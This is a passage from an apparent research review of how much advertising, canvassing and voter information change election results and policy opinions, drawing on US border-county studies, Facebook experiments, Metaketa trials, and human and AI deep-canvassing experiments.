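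One would expect an average near zero even if the advertisements worked, because Meta removed both sides' advertisements at once. Allcott and colleagues could partly separate the effects of each side's advertisements because Democrats saw mostly Democratic ones and Republicans mostly Republican ones. Among partisans, the advertising appears to have gained their own party 2.0 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. This is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the advertising had no effect. At $25 per thousand impressions, the upper end of the interval would mean 30 net votes for every $1,000 of extra spending, which would be well worth the money to a campaign.

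Campaigns also used Facebook more to raise money than to change minds. Of the presidential ad impressions in the control group, 46 percent asked for donations and 26 percent aimed to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already chosen a candidate. The experiment therefore measured the effect of Facebook advertising as campaigns used it in 2020, and a campaign that used it mainly for persuasion might have a larger effect. The participants were all volunteers who reported their votes in surveys, and the experiment covered only the last weeks of a race in which nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump.

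### Neighbours who see different advertisements

The clearest evidence that advertising changes votes comes from two studies without random assignment. Both rely on how American broadcasters divide the country into media markets. Each county belongs to one market, usually centred on a big city, and campaigns buy television time for a whole market. Neighbouring counties on either side of a market border can therefore see very different amounts of political advertising, even though no campaign chose to treat them differently.

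*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) gives the example of Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois. Both are rural, with about 22,000 inhabitants each and similar incomes. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis television market, which also serves Missouri, a competitive state in 2008. In the 60 days before that year's election, St. Louis stations broadcast thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's market broadcast fewer than twenty.

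Spenkuch and Toniatti compared pairs of counties like these across the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Neighbouring counties can vote differently for many reasons, so the researchers tested whether a county became more Democratic, compared with its neighbour, in years when its residents saw relatively more Democratic advertising. They used audience data from the ratings company Nielsen to estimate how many advertisements people had seen, not just how many had aired.

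When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one side than for the other, that side's margin of victory grew by about half a percentage point, or a quarter of a point in vote share. Total turnout barely changed.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) extended the method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They counted how many more advertisements aired for the Democrat than for the Republican in the last two months of each campaign. One analysis used neighbouring counties, while the other used every county with data and compared changes over time within the same state.

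Their presidential results depend heavily on the research design. Adjusting only for the year, an advantage of 100 airings goes with an extra 0.158 points of vote share. When neighbouring counties are compared, the figure drops to 0.018. Most of the simple correlation evidently arises because campaigns advertise more in places where they were going to do well anyway.

| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 more airings (points) | Effect of a very large swing in airings (points) |
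|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 | 1.35 |
| House of Representatives | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 | 1.5 |

The ranges in the middle column cover both analyses. The last column shows the effect of moving the balance of advertising from three standard deviations in one party's favour to three in the other's. In a presidential race, that is a swing of about 2,800 airings, more than almost any campaign could achieve.

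Per airing, advertising for state treasurer candidates has more than ten times the effect of advertising for presidential candidates, probably because voters know less about the candidates for treasurer. In surveys that Sides and colleagues analysed, 15 percent of people could not place the presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 47 percent for House candidates. Canvassing and mail also have larger effects where voters have little other information, such as in judicial races without party labels.

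Anything else that changed at the same time on only one side of a border could bias the border method's estimates. Both teams tested for such bias by checking whether future advertising predicted past results, and generally found that it did not. Border counties are also smaller and poorer than other counties. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that the effect was nearly twice as large in counties with fewer college graduates, so the estimates may be somewhat too high for the electorate as a whole.

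### Changed minds or changed turnout?

The two border studies agree on the size of the effect but not on its cause. Spenkuch and Toniatti think that advertising mostly changes who votes. They used registration records to compare partisans living close to a market border. On the side with about 20 more Democratic advertisements per person, turnout among registered Democrats was one or two points higher relative to turnout among Republicans. Total turnout would stay the same if one party's gains matched the other's losses. If they are right, television advertising can win elections without persuading many people to switch sides.

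Sides and colleagues think that advertising changes minds. Their best evidence is that it helps only the candidate it promotes. If presidential advertising brought more Democrats to the polls, the party's candidates for other offices should gain too, but they did not in comparisons of neighbouring counties. An advantage in advertising also did not change the balance of partisan turnout in those comparisons. Both effects appear in the analysis of all counties, but they are small, and that analysis is more open to bias.

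Acronym's experiment supports Sides and colleagues' position. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimates imply that ten extra television advertisements widen the gap in partisan turnout by around 0.8 points, while hundreds of Acronym's online impressions widened it by 0.7. A thirty-second television spot surely has more effect than a post that someone scrolls past, and Acronym was targeting people with weak loyalties, but the difference in effect per advertisement is still very large. Persuasion probably accounts for most of the effect of television, though neither study observed how any individual voted.

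### How tiny effects add up

The border studies and the experiments seem to disagree, since one group finds effects and the other mostly does not. But they measure different quantities. If every viewing adds the same amount, then:

change in margin = effect of one viewing × (viewings for one side − viewings for the other)

Spenkuch and Toniatti found that 22 viewings shifted the vote margin by half a point, or 0.023 points per viewing. That is one net vote for every 4,400 viewings. The data of Sides and colleagues imply a similar effect. They estimate that each airing in 2012 reached the equivalent of 3 or 4 percent of the audience, so 100 airings amount to three or four viewings per person. By that estimate, each viewing changed vote share by 0.005 to 0.009 points, compared with 0.011 in Spenkuch and Toniatti's study.

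No experiment could detect an effect this small from a single viewing. The simple two-group design described earlier would need about 150 million voters in each group, and the two groups together would exceed the turnout in any American election. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.85 points is compatible with an effect this small. The Facebook experiment is also compatible with it. The partisans in that experiment saw on average 55 more presidential advertisements for their own party than for the other. If a Facebook impression had as much effect as a television viewing, which is a generous assumption, the border estimate would predict a gain of about 1.3 net votes per 100 people. Allcott and colleagues' interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, which includes 1.3.

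The 0.7-point effect on vote choice in the 2016 survey experiments, if it is real, is harder to reconcile with the border studies. It is about 60 times the effect of one viewing in those studies. If every viewing had a lasting effect of that size, an advantage of 22 viewings would produce a 15-point effect, far larger than any observed. Some of the difference must come from attention, since people at home can leave the room. Much of the rest is probably because the effects fade. The gains from Governor Perry's television advertising in Texas vanished within a week, and Sides and colleagues found that advertisements aired in September and October affected the November result, while summer advertisements did not. The difference between an immediate answer and a later vote also matters when researchers compare AI systems with advertisements.

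Adding up effects also assumes that the fiftieth viewing has as much effect as the first. Spenkuch and Toniatti found approximately constant returns, and Sides and colleagues saw returns diminish only at very high volumes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that their advertisements moved opinions of the candidates about as much in battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, as elsewhere. But the effect on vote choice was 1.7 points lower in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0, so heavy exposure may still weaken the effect of further advertisements.

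These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much opposing campaigns cancel each other out, as Zaller suggested. In the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign, the average adult saw about 45 television advertisements for Barack Obama and 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that the two campaigns together affected about 2.2 million voting decisions, but that cutting Obama's advertising to McCain's level would have narrowed his lead by only a little over half a million votes. If Obama had stopped advertising on television while McCain continued, he would have lost about one point of his margin. The two sides' television advertising does cancel out to some extent, but giving it up would not by itself cause a party to lose by a landslide.

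A big enough advertising advantage can still be worth buying. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate the cost at about $170 per vote in a presidential race, and Sides and colleagues at $365. At the higher price, a $10 million advantage in one state would gain some 27,000 votes, more than the winning margin in several states in 2016. But an advantage is hard to keep because the other side usually responds with its own advertising. In the races for Congress and state office that Sides and colleagues studied, the average difference between the two parties' advertising was close to zero.

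## Does information about politicians change votes in developing democracies?

In American elections, advertising helps candidates more when voters hardly know them, as in races for state treasurer. If ignorance makes people easier to persuade, information should have large effects in poorer democracies, where many voters lack basic facts about their representatives. In Sierra Leone, only one voter in four can name even one duty of a member of parliament. In a survey in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, 80 percent of parents of primary school children did not know how the school had done in the latest national examinations, and a quarter could not say whether it had toilets.

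Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster (2018), in *Debates*, express the idea in a standard model of learning:

new opinion = w × new information + (1 − w) × old opinion

w = variance of old opinion ÷ (variance of old opinion + variance of the noise in the information)

If a voter's existing impression of a candidate and the new information both have a variance of 1, the voter gives the new information a weight of one half. If the impression is vaguer, with a variance of 4, the weight rises to 0.8. The same leaflet should therefore have a larger effect in a place with little news. Donors and civil society groups have spent heavily based on this assumption, but the largest coordinated test of it found no effect on votes.

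### The Metaketa trials

Earlier experiments had given mixed results, and journals rarely publish studies that find no effect. EGAP, a network of researchers who study governance, therefore planned seven randomised trials under the name Metaketa, a Basque word for accumulation. The teams agreed on a common design and registered a joint analysis before they saw any data. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The seventh, about crimes by politicians in India, never took place.

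Each team gave voters factual, non-partisan information about politicians within two months of an election. Voters received it privately, by leaflet, text message or video. The information covered the work of National Assembly members in Benin, the quality of public services in Burkina Faso, and the misuse of public money in Brazil, Mexico and one of the two Ugandan trials. The other Ugandan trial covered candidates' policies and experience.

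The effect should depend on what a voter already believes. In Benin, researchers first asked people whether their deputy took part in plenary sessions more or less than other deputies. Voters were in the good news group if their deputy's record was better than they had guessed (for example, "much more" rather than "a little less"), and in the bad news group if it was worse. When the guess matched the record, the information counted as good news if the record was above the median. The Mexican team had no such survey and used the record alone. Across the trials, the correlation between what voters believed and what politicians had done was only 0.05, so people had a lot to learn.

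Dunning and colleagues predicted that good news would raise support for the incumbent and bad news would lower it. Among 24,007 observations, good news raised support by 0.62 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.95 to 3.19. Bad news raised it by 0.36 points, with an interval from −2.80 to 3.51. Neither effect differs significantly from zero, and no single trial found a significant effect on vote choice. The researchers repeated the analysis in 18,886 ways, varying every choice their plan had left open. Fewer than 1 percent of these analyses found a significant effect on votes.

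But the trials could reliably detect only large effects. According to Dunning and colleagues, the information would have had to change the votes of about five people in every hundred to give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. The confidence intervals are more informative, and they rule out an average gain of more than 3.2 points from good news or a loss of more than 2.8 points from bad news. A two-point effect is still possible and could decide a close mayoral race. Kalla and Broockman's interval for late campaign contact in the United States has an upper limit of 0.55 points, so the evidence for minimal effects is much more precise there.

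The measurement is also in some doubt, because the joint analysis relied on what people told interviewers after the election. In the Mexican survey, good news appeared to reduce votes for incumbents, although the estimate was not significant. But according to EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations*, a summary of the same experiment, the leaflets raised the incumbent party's vote share by three points. The Mexican team trusts the official precinct results more, because the survey's secret-ballot method confused many respondents.

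### Where the information failed

For information to change a vote, a voter has to receive it, understand it, believe it and consider it important. On average, the Metaketa information did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort. It therefore seems to have failed before voters had to weigh it against their party loyalty. Dunning and colleagues also found no sign that the information's effect depended on voters' ethnic or party ties to the politician.

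A likely reason for the small effects is that voters received little information. A voter might get one leaflet or text message during a whole campaign, and how well people understood the information varied greatly between trials. Disbelief is a less likely reason, since the information had no greater effect on people who considered the source credible, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

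Some of the information may also have seemed irrelevant to voters, since a deputy's record in plenary sessions may mean little to someone who wants a road or a clinic. In Benin, the information had more effect when the team also explained why a deputy's legislative work matters. EGAP reports that voters in Mexico already had pessimistic and fairly accurate beliefs about misspending, so the leaflets did not change those beliefs on average.

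Politicians can also try to undermine bad news about themselves, and there were signs that they did so in Mexico. But this can't be the main reason the information didn't change votes, because trials without any such response also found no effect.

The last possibility is that voters received the information in private and had no reason to discuss it. Three of the teams tested this by also presenting the information in public. Together, the public versions produced a large and significant gain from good news but none from bad news, and most of that gain came from a single trial.

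### Corruption in surveys and in elections

Voters punish corruption much more in surveys than in real elections. In *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, Incerti (2020) combined the results of experiments that told voters about corrupt politicians. On average, this information reduced corrupt candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments and by zero in field experiments.

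Incerti attributes much of this gap to the survey setting. A respondent gives up nothing by rejecting an invented corrupt mayor, and doing so is the respectable answer. A real voter may have to abandon a preferred party, or a mayor who got the streets paved, for a rival who might be just as corrupt. Some survey experiments try to include these trade-offs by making people choose between candidates who differ in several ways, but the trade-offs are still hypothetical.

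The field experiments also had weak messages, and some people never received them, so the finding of no effect may understate how voters would react if they absorbed the information. The field result is still the better guide for predicting an election, because real campaigns also struggle to reach people and hold their attention. Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from surveys, so it may be a poor guide to elections for the same reason.

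An average of zero can also hide real effects. Chong, De La O and colleagues found in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* that news of corruption reduced support for incumbent parties in Mexican local elections, but also lowered turnout and support for challengers. If both sides lose voters, the incumbent's share of the vote may hardly change.

### Reaching most of a town

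A much larger campaign in Mexico did change votes. In the week before the municipal elections of July 2018, Borde Político, a group that promotes open government, ran 26-second video advertisements on Facebook. Each reported the share of a federal infrastructure grant that the local government had misspent or failed to account for, according to official auditors. *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, by Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, studied the results in 124 municipalities. A random third had no advertisements. In another third, the group targeted adults in one-fifth of each municipality, and in the rest it targeted four-fifths.

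The incumbent party gained 6.1 points in the targeted areas where the auditors had found little or nothing wrong. It lost 2.4 points where they had found more, but that loss was not statistically significant. As in the Metaketa trials, voters did not clearly punish bad performance. One reason may be that incumbents with poor records had already lost everyone but their core supporters as a new anti-corruption party swept the country.

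Clean incumbents gained more when the campaign targeted a larger share of their constituents. In targeted areas, they gained 7.9 points when the campaign covered 80 percent of the municipality and 2.2 points when it covered 20 percent. Yet a smaller share of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of the advertisements at 80 percent coverage (14 percent) than at 20 percent coverage (19 percent). In the municipalities with 80 percent coverage, clean incumbents gained about as much in the areas that the advertisements did not target.

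Viewing the advertisements can hardly explain effects this large by itself. If only people who saw them changed their votes, the incumbent party would have had to win over between 35 and 78 percent of the viewers who did not already support it. (The article's text gives the upper figure as 71 percent, but its calculation yields 78.) Enríquez and colleagues think that people also talked to each other about the audits. The effects were larger in municipalities where more residents were friends with each other on Facebook, and there was little sign that candidates or newspapers had taken up the audits.

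But the evidence that coverage matters comes from few municipalities. Only about half had clean audits, which leaves roughly twenty in each of the three groups. To check whether chance could explain the results, the researchers reshuffled the assignment 5,000 times. In targeted areas, 6.2 percent of the reshuffles produced a bigger gap between high and low coverage than the real one, and a test for gaps in either direction would roughly double that figure. In untargeted areas, the share was 2.9 percent. The registered plan also set no cutoff between clean and less clean municipalities, although dividing them into quartiles gave similar results.

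Enríquez and colleagues suggest that non-partisan facts were newer and more credible to Mexican voters than party advertising is to voters in richer countries. The election was also unusually fluid, with weak party loyalties and corruption as a leading issue.

### Debates and meetings

In Sierra Leone, Bidwell and colleagues tested the effect of showing voters candidate debates, which offer more than a single fact about an incumbent. Before the 2012 parliamentary elections, the civil society organisation Search for Common Ground filmed debates between the candidates in 14 constituencies. The researchers randomly picked 112 of 224 polling centres, where the organisation projected the films for large crowds, usually on the wall of the building where people would vote.

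The candidate an expert panel judged the best debater gained 3.5 percentage points in the official count at those centres, with a standard error of 1.6, even though 89 percent of voters in the researchers' exit poll had chosen the party traditionally associated with their ethnic group. The share of voters who knew roughly how much development money a member of parliament controls also rose, from 3 to 17 percent, and they still remembered it one to five weeks after the screening.

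The crowds may not have been essential. In other communities, the researchers showed the same films to individuals at home on a tablet. In the closest comparison, private viewing raised the vote for the best debater by about as much as a public screening did, even though the screenings taught people more. The estimate for private viewing is imprecise, at 0.058 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.040. People who heard only an audio summary of the candidates' policies and qualifications learned almost as much as those who watched the debate, but the summary had no clear effect on their votes. Seeing rivals answer the same questions may therefore have mattered more than watching in a group.

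Candidates also responded to the screenings by visiting those communities more often and increasing the value of the gifts they handed out by about 31 percent. The 3.5 points therefore include any votes this extra campaigning won, but the similar result for private viewing suggests that there were not many.

In the Philippines, the parties themselves provided the information. For *Policy Deliberation and Voter Persuasion* (2020), López-Moctezuma, Wantchekon and colleagues worked with two small parties in the 2013 congressional election, one campaigning mainly on women's rights and the other for the urban poor. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, the parties held two or three meetings of about 40 people each. Party representatives presented their programme, then spent more than an hour answering questions and debating it with residents. Elsewhere, the parties campaigned as usual with leaflets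 and rallies.

Across 39 neighbourhoods, the meetings raised the parties' share of the vote by 1.1 points (P = 0.048). The parties had only 2.4 percent where they campaigned as usual, so their vote grew by almost half. About 8 percent of the people who voted in this contest had attended. If the whole gain came from them, attending made a person about 14 points more likely to vote for the party. Voters were choosing from more than 130 parties for seats reserved for under-represented groups, so most probably had no firm preference to overcome.

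Opponents interfered here too. In two of the 13 municipalities, officials allied with a rival party blocked the meetings in the neighbourhood the researchers had selected, and in a third the local authorities made them impossible.

### Does it matter that the neighbours hear it too?

| Experiment | How the information reached voters | Effect on vote share (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
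| Metaketa, good news | Privately | 0.6 | −2.0 to 3.2 |
| Metaketa, bad news | Privately | 0.4 | −2.8 to 3.5 |
| Mexico, clean incumbents | Facebook, 20% of municipality targeted | 2.2 | −3.1 to 7.5 |
| Mexico, clean incumbents | Facebook, 80% of municipality targeted | 7.9 | 2.6 to 13.2 |
| Sierra Leone, best debater | Public screening | 3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| Philippines, small parties | Public meeting | 1.1 | not given (P = 0.048) |

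The intervals for Mexico and Sierra Leone are calculated from the published standard errors. The Mexican figures are for targeted areas. The Metaketa figures measure the share of surveyed voters who said they had supported the incumbent.

In all the clear successes, the information reached many people who lived near one another and could talk about it. This could matter because people who missed a message can hear it from a neighbour, and discussion may make it easier to understand and remember. Voters may also be more willing to back a candidate if they know that others have heard the same good report.

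But the evidence doesn't show that shared exposure is necessary. Private viewing seems to have worked in Sierra Leone. In the Philippines, both groups of neighbourhoods had public events, because the usual campaign included rallies that often drew more than 100 people. The meetings added a chance to question the party. Borde Político also told some viewers how much of their municipality the campaign could reach. This had no significant extra effect, though few people watched long enough to get to that part.

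The successes also conflict less with the Metaketa result than they seem to, because the intervals overlap widely. The gain from the screenings in Sierra Leone does not differ significantly from the average effect of good news in the Metaketa trials. Only the Mexican campaign at 80 percent coverage clearly did better.

If that result holds up, most of the evidence on persuasion has a gap. A trial that sends leaflets to a few scattered voters measures the leaflet's effect on people whose neighbours have not seen it. The same leaflet might have a larger effect if the whole town received it, and estimates of the limits of persuasion based on scattered voters would then be too low.

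## Why do opinions on issues move more than votes?

Campaigns rarely change votes in general elections in the United States, but people there do change their opinions on issues. In surveys, an opinion article or a short video typically moves support for a policy by about five percentage points, while the campaign advertisements of 2016 moved vote choice by less than one point. Working America's doorstep conversations about candidates in the autumn of 2016 had an average effect of zero, but two years later, canvassers who talked about immigration changed some opinions for months. This is probably because voters already know a lot about the candidates in a big election, and because an opinion on one issue is only a small part of what decides a vote.

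### How far opinions move

Coppock (2021) estimates in *Persuasion in Parallel* that a persuasive message typically moves policy opinion by five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. In one of the book's experiments, people read a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat income tax. Among people recruited through an online labour market, support rose by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale for Republicans (standard error 0.20) and by 0.54 points for Democrats (standard error 0.15).

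Coppock argues that opposing groups nearly always move in the same direction and by similar amounts. The claim about similar amounts fits less well here, because Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, a statistically significant difference. But Democrats did move towards a Republican's proposal, and Coppock found no group in any of his experiments that moved away from the argument it had read. The effects faded to between a third and a half of their original size within ten days.

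Some conversations have longer-lasting effects. In deep canvassing, a canvasser spends about ten minutes exchanging personal stories with a voter and listens without judging. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in Miami-Dade County, Florida, which had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, then encouraged them to see transgender people's experiences in that light. A placebo group talked about recycling instead. The 501 voters who came to the door later received invitations to surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit. Those assigned the deep canvass felt about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a survey scale called a feeling thermometer, and they were still more accepting three months later.

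The evidence that the conversations raised support for the law is weaker. The first two follow-up surveys showed no difference between the groups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it in later surveys. Support was then 0.36 points higher in the deep-canvass group, on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap was 0.40 points just after everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and 0.30 at three months. The last two results are statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in one direction.

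Larger trials found smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, reported three experiments with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The average effect among everyone who came to the door had been 0.16 standard deviations in Miami, but it was 0.08 in the two new doorstep experiments and 0.04 in the third, which used phone calls.

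One of the new experiments, on unauthorised immigrants, took place before the 2018 congressional elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Deep canvassing raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29 to 33 percent. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points (P = 0.058). The second measure is the better comparison with an election, because a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

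A shorter version of the immigration conversation, with arguments and corrections of common misconceptions but no personal stories, had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman credited the full version's effect to the combination of stories and non-judgemental listening. *Listen for a change?* tested the two separately in video calls between professional canvassers and 1,485 people. Telling a story about an undocumented immigrant changed attitudes for at least five weeks, but it worked just as well without the non-judgemental listening.

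If stories are the main reason deep canvassing changes opinions, software may be able to change them too. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that detected the topic of a person's social media messages and replied with relevant facts and stories prewritten by people. After statistical adjustment, the program appeared to reduce prejudice against transgender people. However, people dropped out of the treatment and control groups at different rates, so those who remained may not have been comparable. The range of effects possible under different assumptions about the missing people included zero.

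In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to discuss either immigration or smartphones with a language model that could write its own replies. The immigration conversation immediately raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14 standard deviations and reduced prejudice by 0.12. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. However, the lasting effect they report is on prejudice, and people can feel warmer towards a group without supporting a change in the law.

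### Loyalty or knowledge?

One explanation for stable votes is partisan loyalty. On this account, voters resist unwelcome information about their own party's candidate and care little about judging the candidates accurately. Campaigns strengthen these loyalties as the election approaches, so late messages have the least effect. Broockman and Kalla call this explanation "partisan intoxication".

The informational explanation assumes that voters are willing to learn but already know most of what matters to them, so each new fact adds little to an opinion already based on many facts. The learning model that Bidwell and colleagues applied to Sierra Leone shows how the same message could win a vote in one race and have almost no effect in another.

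Suppose a voter rates candidates from 0 to 100 and plans to support one whom she rates at 50. She rates the opponent at 40. A message about the opponent would, by itself, justify a rating of 70, but she knows that such messages are unreliable and gives its noise a variance of 400. If she knows little about the opponent, the variance of her existing opinion might be 225. If she knows the opponent well, it might be only 25. Her new rating depends on the weight, w, that she gives the message:

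little-known opponent: w = 225 ÷ (225 + 400) = 0.36, so the new rating is 40 + 0.36 × 30 = 50.8

well-known opponent: w = 25 ÷ (25 + 400) = 0.06, so the new rating is 40 + 0.06 × 30 = 41.8

She switches her vote to the little-known opponent but not to the well-known one, although she trusts the message equally in both cases and has no party loyalty.

Each message also reduces the effect of the next. If she kept receiving equally favourable, independent messages about the little-known opponent, the first would add 10.8 points to her rating, the second about 5 and the eleventh less than half a point. By the end of a presidential campaign, most voters have heard far more than eleven things about each candidate. Real people may learn even more slowly, since laboratory studies in the 1960s found that they revise their beliefs less than the model predicts.

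The informational explanation fits the larger effects of advertising in races for lower offices. It may also explain why early canvassing in Ohio lost its effect, because voters in the control group could have learned the same things from the news by November. Neither explanation accounts for forgetting, which probably ended Governor Perry's gains in Texas.

### A test in the 2020 election

Most field experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict weak effects late in a partisan race. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla 2023) uses a case in which the predictions differ. By 2020, Donald Trump had been in the news daily for four years as president, and voters knew much less about Joe Biden. If loyalty blocks persuasion, messages about either candidate should have little effect, but if existing knowledge is the obstacle, messages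 about Biden should have more effect than messages about Trump.

During the campaign, Broockman and Kalla ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages. They showed people messages for or against one of the candidates, or no message, and then asked how they would vote. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, Kalla said the main result was that messages about Biden, positive or negative, moved the vote margin by about four points, compared with one and a half for messages about Trump. A four-point change in the margin means that about two people in a hundred switched sides, if nobody became undecided or stopped being undecided. Kalla warned against expecting effects of this size in a real election, so the difference between the two candidates is more informative than the size of either effect.

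Some Republicans moved towards Biden after seeing pro-Biden messages, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones. The messages therefore did more than remind Democrats to support their own candidate.

Specific messages also worked better than vague ones. Kalla observed that Democrats often attacked Trump as bad for democracy without saying what he had done. The three most effective pro-Biden messages described Biden's response to Ebola as vice president, the laws he had helped pass with Republican votes, and his childhood in a struggling family in Scranton, Pennsylvania. Kalla noted that the last contains almost nothing about policy. A campaign may gain more votes by telling people about an unfamiliar candidate than by changing their minds about an issue.

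Voters who read criticism of Trump rated him lower on the subject of the message, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed. Even when voters accept a particular criticism, they weigh it against everything else they know about the candidate.

These results are strong evidence that partisans sometimes act on unwelcome information, but they don't show that loyalty is unimportant. Broockman and Kalla could not randomise how much people knew about each candidate, and Trump and Biden differed in many other ways. People who love or hate a politician also have firm opinions, which may owe more to loyalty than to knowledge. In the model, a low variance has the same effect whatever produced it. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, also found that the political setting has some effect, and an election campaign is usually more hostile than a questionnaire.

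The informational explanation is also hard to disprove. Coppock, *Information processing*, a draft chapter of the same book, gives the example of people who think there is only a 1 percent chance that climate change is real. They read a scientific report that the earth is warming. Because they believe scientists would publish such a report whether or not it was true, they put the chance of seeing it at 99 percent if climate change is real and 98 percent if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then raises their belief only from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, so they would look stubborn to anyone watching even though they had followed the rule perfectly.

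If people can start with any belief and any degree of distrust, the theory can fit any result. To test it, Broockman and Kalla had to assume that voters knew less about Biden than about Trump and found messages about both men similarly credible.

The two explanations also overlap in practice, because a party label is information about a candidate. In the interview, Kalla argued that voters learn a lot about Biden and Trump from knowing that one is a Democrat and the other a Republican, and that the label has become more informative as each party has become more uniform. A voter who relies on it may look blindly loyal while making a reasonable guess about what the candidate will do.

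### From an opinion to a vote

A candidate is a bundle of positions. Suppose a voter cares equally about ten issues and agrees with the Republican candidate on seven and the Democrat on three. If a canvasser wins her over to the Democrat's position on immigration, she still agrees with the Republican on six issues out of ten, and her vote stays the same. Only someone close to evenly divided would switch. If a message changes the opinions of five people in a hundred, and this tips the vote of one in ten of them, then:

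effect on votes = opinions changed × share of those people who switch = 5 points × 0.1 = 0.5 points

One in ten is only an illustration, but any small share would give a similar result. The immigration conversation that changed opinions in 2018 could have had an effect of this size on votes, and few of the field experiments on candidate choice could have detected it.

The pattern Coppock found doesn't remove this obstacle. In a published conversation with Mutz and Little about the book, Druckman points out that when both sides move together, the gap between them remains. If everyone becomes slightly more favourable to immigration, most Republicans will still be closer to their own party's position than to the Democrats'.

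Election results also suggest that issues influence votes only modestly. National Affairs' *Changing parties* summarises a study that compared different races on the same ballot, so the same people were voting in each. When the midpoint between the two candidates' ideologies shifted by one standard deviation, the average penalty was 0.6 points of vote share.

Voters may respond weakly because they don't know where the candidates stand. Broockman (2025) reports that people who learn that a candidate agrees with them on an issue become about 14 percentage points more likely to vote for that candidate, in both general elections and primaries. This fits the 2008 Oregon experiment with supporters of abortion rights, in which the messages worked by connecting a candidate to an opinion voters already held. A message that changes an opinion without making that connection may not change any votes.

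In a general election, voters often infer a candidate's positions from the party label. Broockman found that voters were three times as likely to learn a candidate's stereotypical positions, such as a Democrat's support for healthcare, as unusual ones. They also learned as much about obscure candidates as about others, which suggests that they were partly learning what the national parties stand for. Candidates may therefore get little credit for unexpected positions.

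People also adopt their preferred party's positions on issues, according to research by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that Kalla and Broockman cite. A Republican whom a canvasser has persuaded to support an immigration policy may hear party leaders attack it and change her mind again, without considering leaving the party. Surveys therefore overstate how much issues decide votes, since some people agree with their candidate only because they already supported the candidate's party.

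Party loyalty is very hard to shift. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) confirmed in survey and field experiments that ordinary campaign messages do not change which party Americans identify with. They then asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse. Twelve percent of partisans said they would switch parties if events favoured the other side, compared with 5 percent of those asked to imagine that nothing had changed. Answers about hypothetical events are a poor guide to behaviour, but even in these scenarios most people said they would stay with their party.

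### Where persuasion could have more effect

In a referendum, people vote on the issue itself, so a changed opinion can directly change a vote. In a party primary, all the candidates have the same party label, so, as Broockman notes, the label cannot help voters tell which candidate is closest to their own views. This may be why field experiments have found larger effects on ballot measures and, less certainly, in primaries. Better persuasion could therefore change who wins nominations and which proposals pass, even if the parties' shares of the general-election vote hardly moved. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively chooses the representative.

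Public opinion can also matter between elections if politicians pay attention to it. An AI developer that wanted lighter regulation, for example, might benefit from persuading the public to support it, even if nobody changed their vote. That would be a narrower power than control of a government, but it might still help the company avoid outside control.

Party leaders could reverse some of these gains by taking the other side. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues and found that arguments still persuaded people when their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed. But a leader's position also affects opinion, and its effect can be larger than the argument's. A Republican might move five points towards a policy after reading an argument and ten points away after learning that the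 party opposes it. Arguments about policy would then have the largest effect on issues where the parties have not yet taken clear sides.

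## What happens when people hear only one side?

Campaigns might look weak only because rivals cancel each other out. Randomised trials rule this out only for the effect of an extra visit or leaflet, because by the autumn of an election year everyone in a trial has already heard months of argument from both parties. A public that had heard only one side might respond very differently.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation for their null results depends partly on the opposing campaign. Besides giving voters new information, a message can draw their attention to something they already know. They argue that this second effect is small late in a general election, because both sides have already drawn attention to whatever favours them. If they are right, late contact would have almost no effect even on a public that one-sided messages could easily sway.

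### How opposing messages offset each other

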